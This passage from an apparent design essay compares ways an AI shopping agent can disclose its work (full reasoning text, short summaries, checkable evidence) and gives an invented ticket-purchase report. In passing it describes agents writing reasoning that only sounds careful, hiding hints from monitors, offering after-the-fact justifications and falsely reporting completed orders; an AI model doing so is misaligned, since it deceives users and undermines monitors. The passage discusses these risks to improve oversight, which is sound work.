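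Another risk is that developers will train models on users' ratings of the reasoning they read. A model may then learn to write reasoning that sounds careful, which would make the text less useful to monitors as well as users. Young suggests, without testing it, that training may already encourage models to avoid mentioning hints in visible answers, where they might look suspicious. This is a good reason to keep at least one version of the reasoning that nobody rewards for its style, and to give monitors and auditors access to it rather than display it by default.

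Short summaries avoid most of these problems because they take seconds to read and the product can remove private details. But the user can't tell what a summary leaves out, and "Chose the best-value seats" may be a polished version of working text that was already incomplete. It is also easy to train a model to write summaries that users approve of, and the interface studies found that people often accept a wrong answer because the process sounds reasonable.

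The third position is to show users evidence they can check, such as the options with prices, the basket and the order record. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents' plans and reasons may be plausible justifications written after the fact, and proposes checking each step against the available evidence before the agent acts. Halimeh and colleagues recommend comparing important actions with the user's stated criteria before carrying them out. They also want sites to tag preselected options and popularity badges so agents can give them less weight.

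Showing users evidence such as screenshots also has limits. A screenshot can expose an address, and a false thank-you page can convince users that an order was placed when it wasn't. Users also have to look at the evidence, and in the earlier Magentic-UI study, linking every claim to a screenshot didn't help them catch more errors.

A complete record does not reveal every influence either. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) sets out three checks for search agents: whether each search follows from a gap in the agent's reasoning, whether the reasoning uses what the search found, and whether the collected information supports the final answer. An agent could pass all three checks and still have bought the headphones because they appeared first.

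### Four questions a user needs answered

A user who didn't watch the run needs to know what the agent assumed, what it rejected, what it changed and how it checked that the task was complete. The table shows how much of this information each kind of disclosure can provide.

| Question | Full working text | Short summary | Checkable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did it assume? | Assumptions the agent put into words | Only those the summary keeps | The values it entered, including ones it never thought about |
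| What did it reject? | Options it discussed, with stated reasons | Usually just the winner | Options it opened, with prices, but not the real reason |
| What did it change? | What it meant to change | What it believes it changed | What the site has recorded |
| How did it check completion? | A claim that it checked | Often just "Done" | The order page it reopened, and when |

Evidence is most useful for the last two questions because the site's records don't depend on what the agent reports. That independence matters most for false completions, where the agent's report is wrong by definition.

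To see what an agent assumed, users need both its own explanation and evidence such as the completed form. An agent can state that it took $150 as the limit for both tickets. But if it accepted a date that the site had filled in, it may have no assumption to report, and the date will appear only in the form.

The reasons for rejecting an option are the hardest to verify, because no record can prove why the agent passed over a pair of seats. The report can still list which pairs the agent opened and which it skipped. "Opened the first 3 of 9 pairs" lets the user see that the order of the listings may have affected the choice, even if the agent's explanation doesn't mention it.

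### A sample report

The following example report is invented. The agent released seats K7 and K8, which came to $161 with fees, and bought two balcony seats instead.

| Part of the report | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Result | Two adjacent balcony seats, C4 and C5, tonight at 8 p.m. Total $148, including $20 in fees. No refunds. |
| Assumed | The $150 limit covers both tickets and all fees. Balcony seats are acceptable. |
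| Rejected | K7 and K8: $161 with fees. One other pair: $155 with fees. Opened the first 3 of 9 pairs on the site and didn't open the other 6. Didn't search resale sites. |
| Changed | Placed one order. Removed K7 and K8 from the basket. Gave the site your name, email address and card. Left the marketing box unticked. |
| Checked | Reopened the order history at 6:42 p.m. It lists one confirmed order for C4 and C5. Didn't check your bank account. [Open order] |

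The report takes less than a minute to read. It doesn't describe C4 and C5 as the best seats available, which the agent couldn't have established after opening only three pairs.

The harness should fill in as much of the report as it can from its own records. It can count the pages the agent opened, copy the total from the order page and list the forms the agent submitted. The model has to write the assumptions, and the product could mark those lines as the agent's own account. If the model wrote the whole report, it could mistakenly say that it had removed K7 and K8.

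Because these tickets are non-refundable, the user should see the first three rows before paying, while they can still ask for a different pair. The last row can only be shown after payment. If the order history is empty, the result should read "Payment submitted, but no order found", with a warning not to buy again until the user has checked for a charge.
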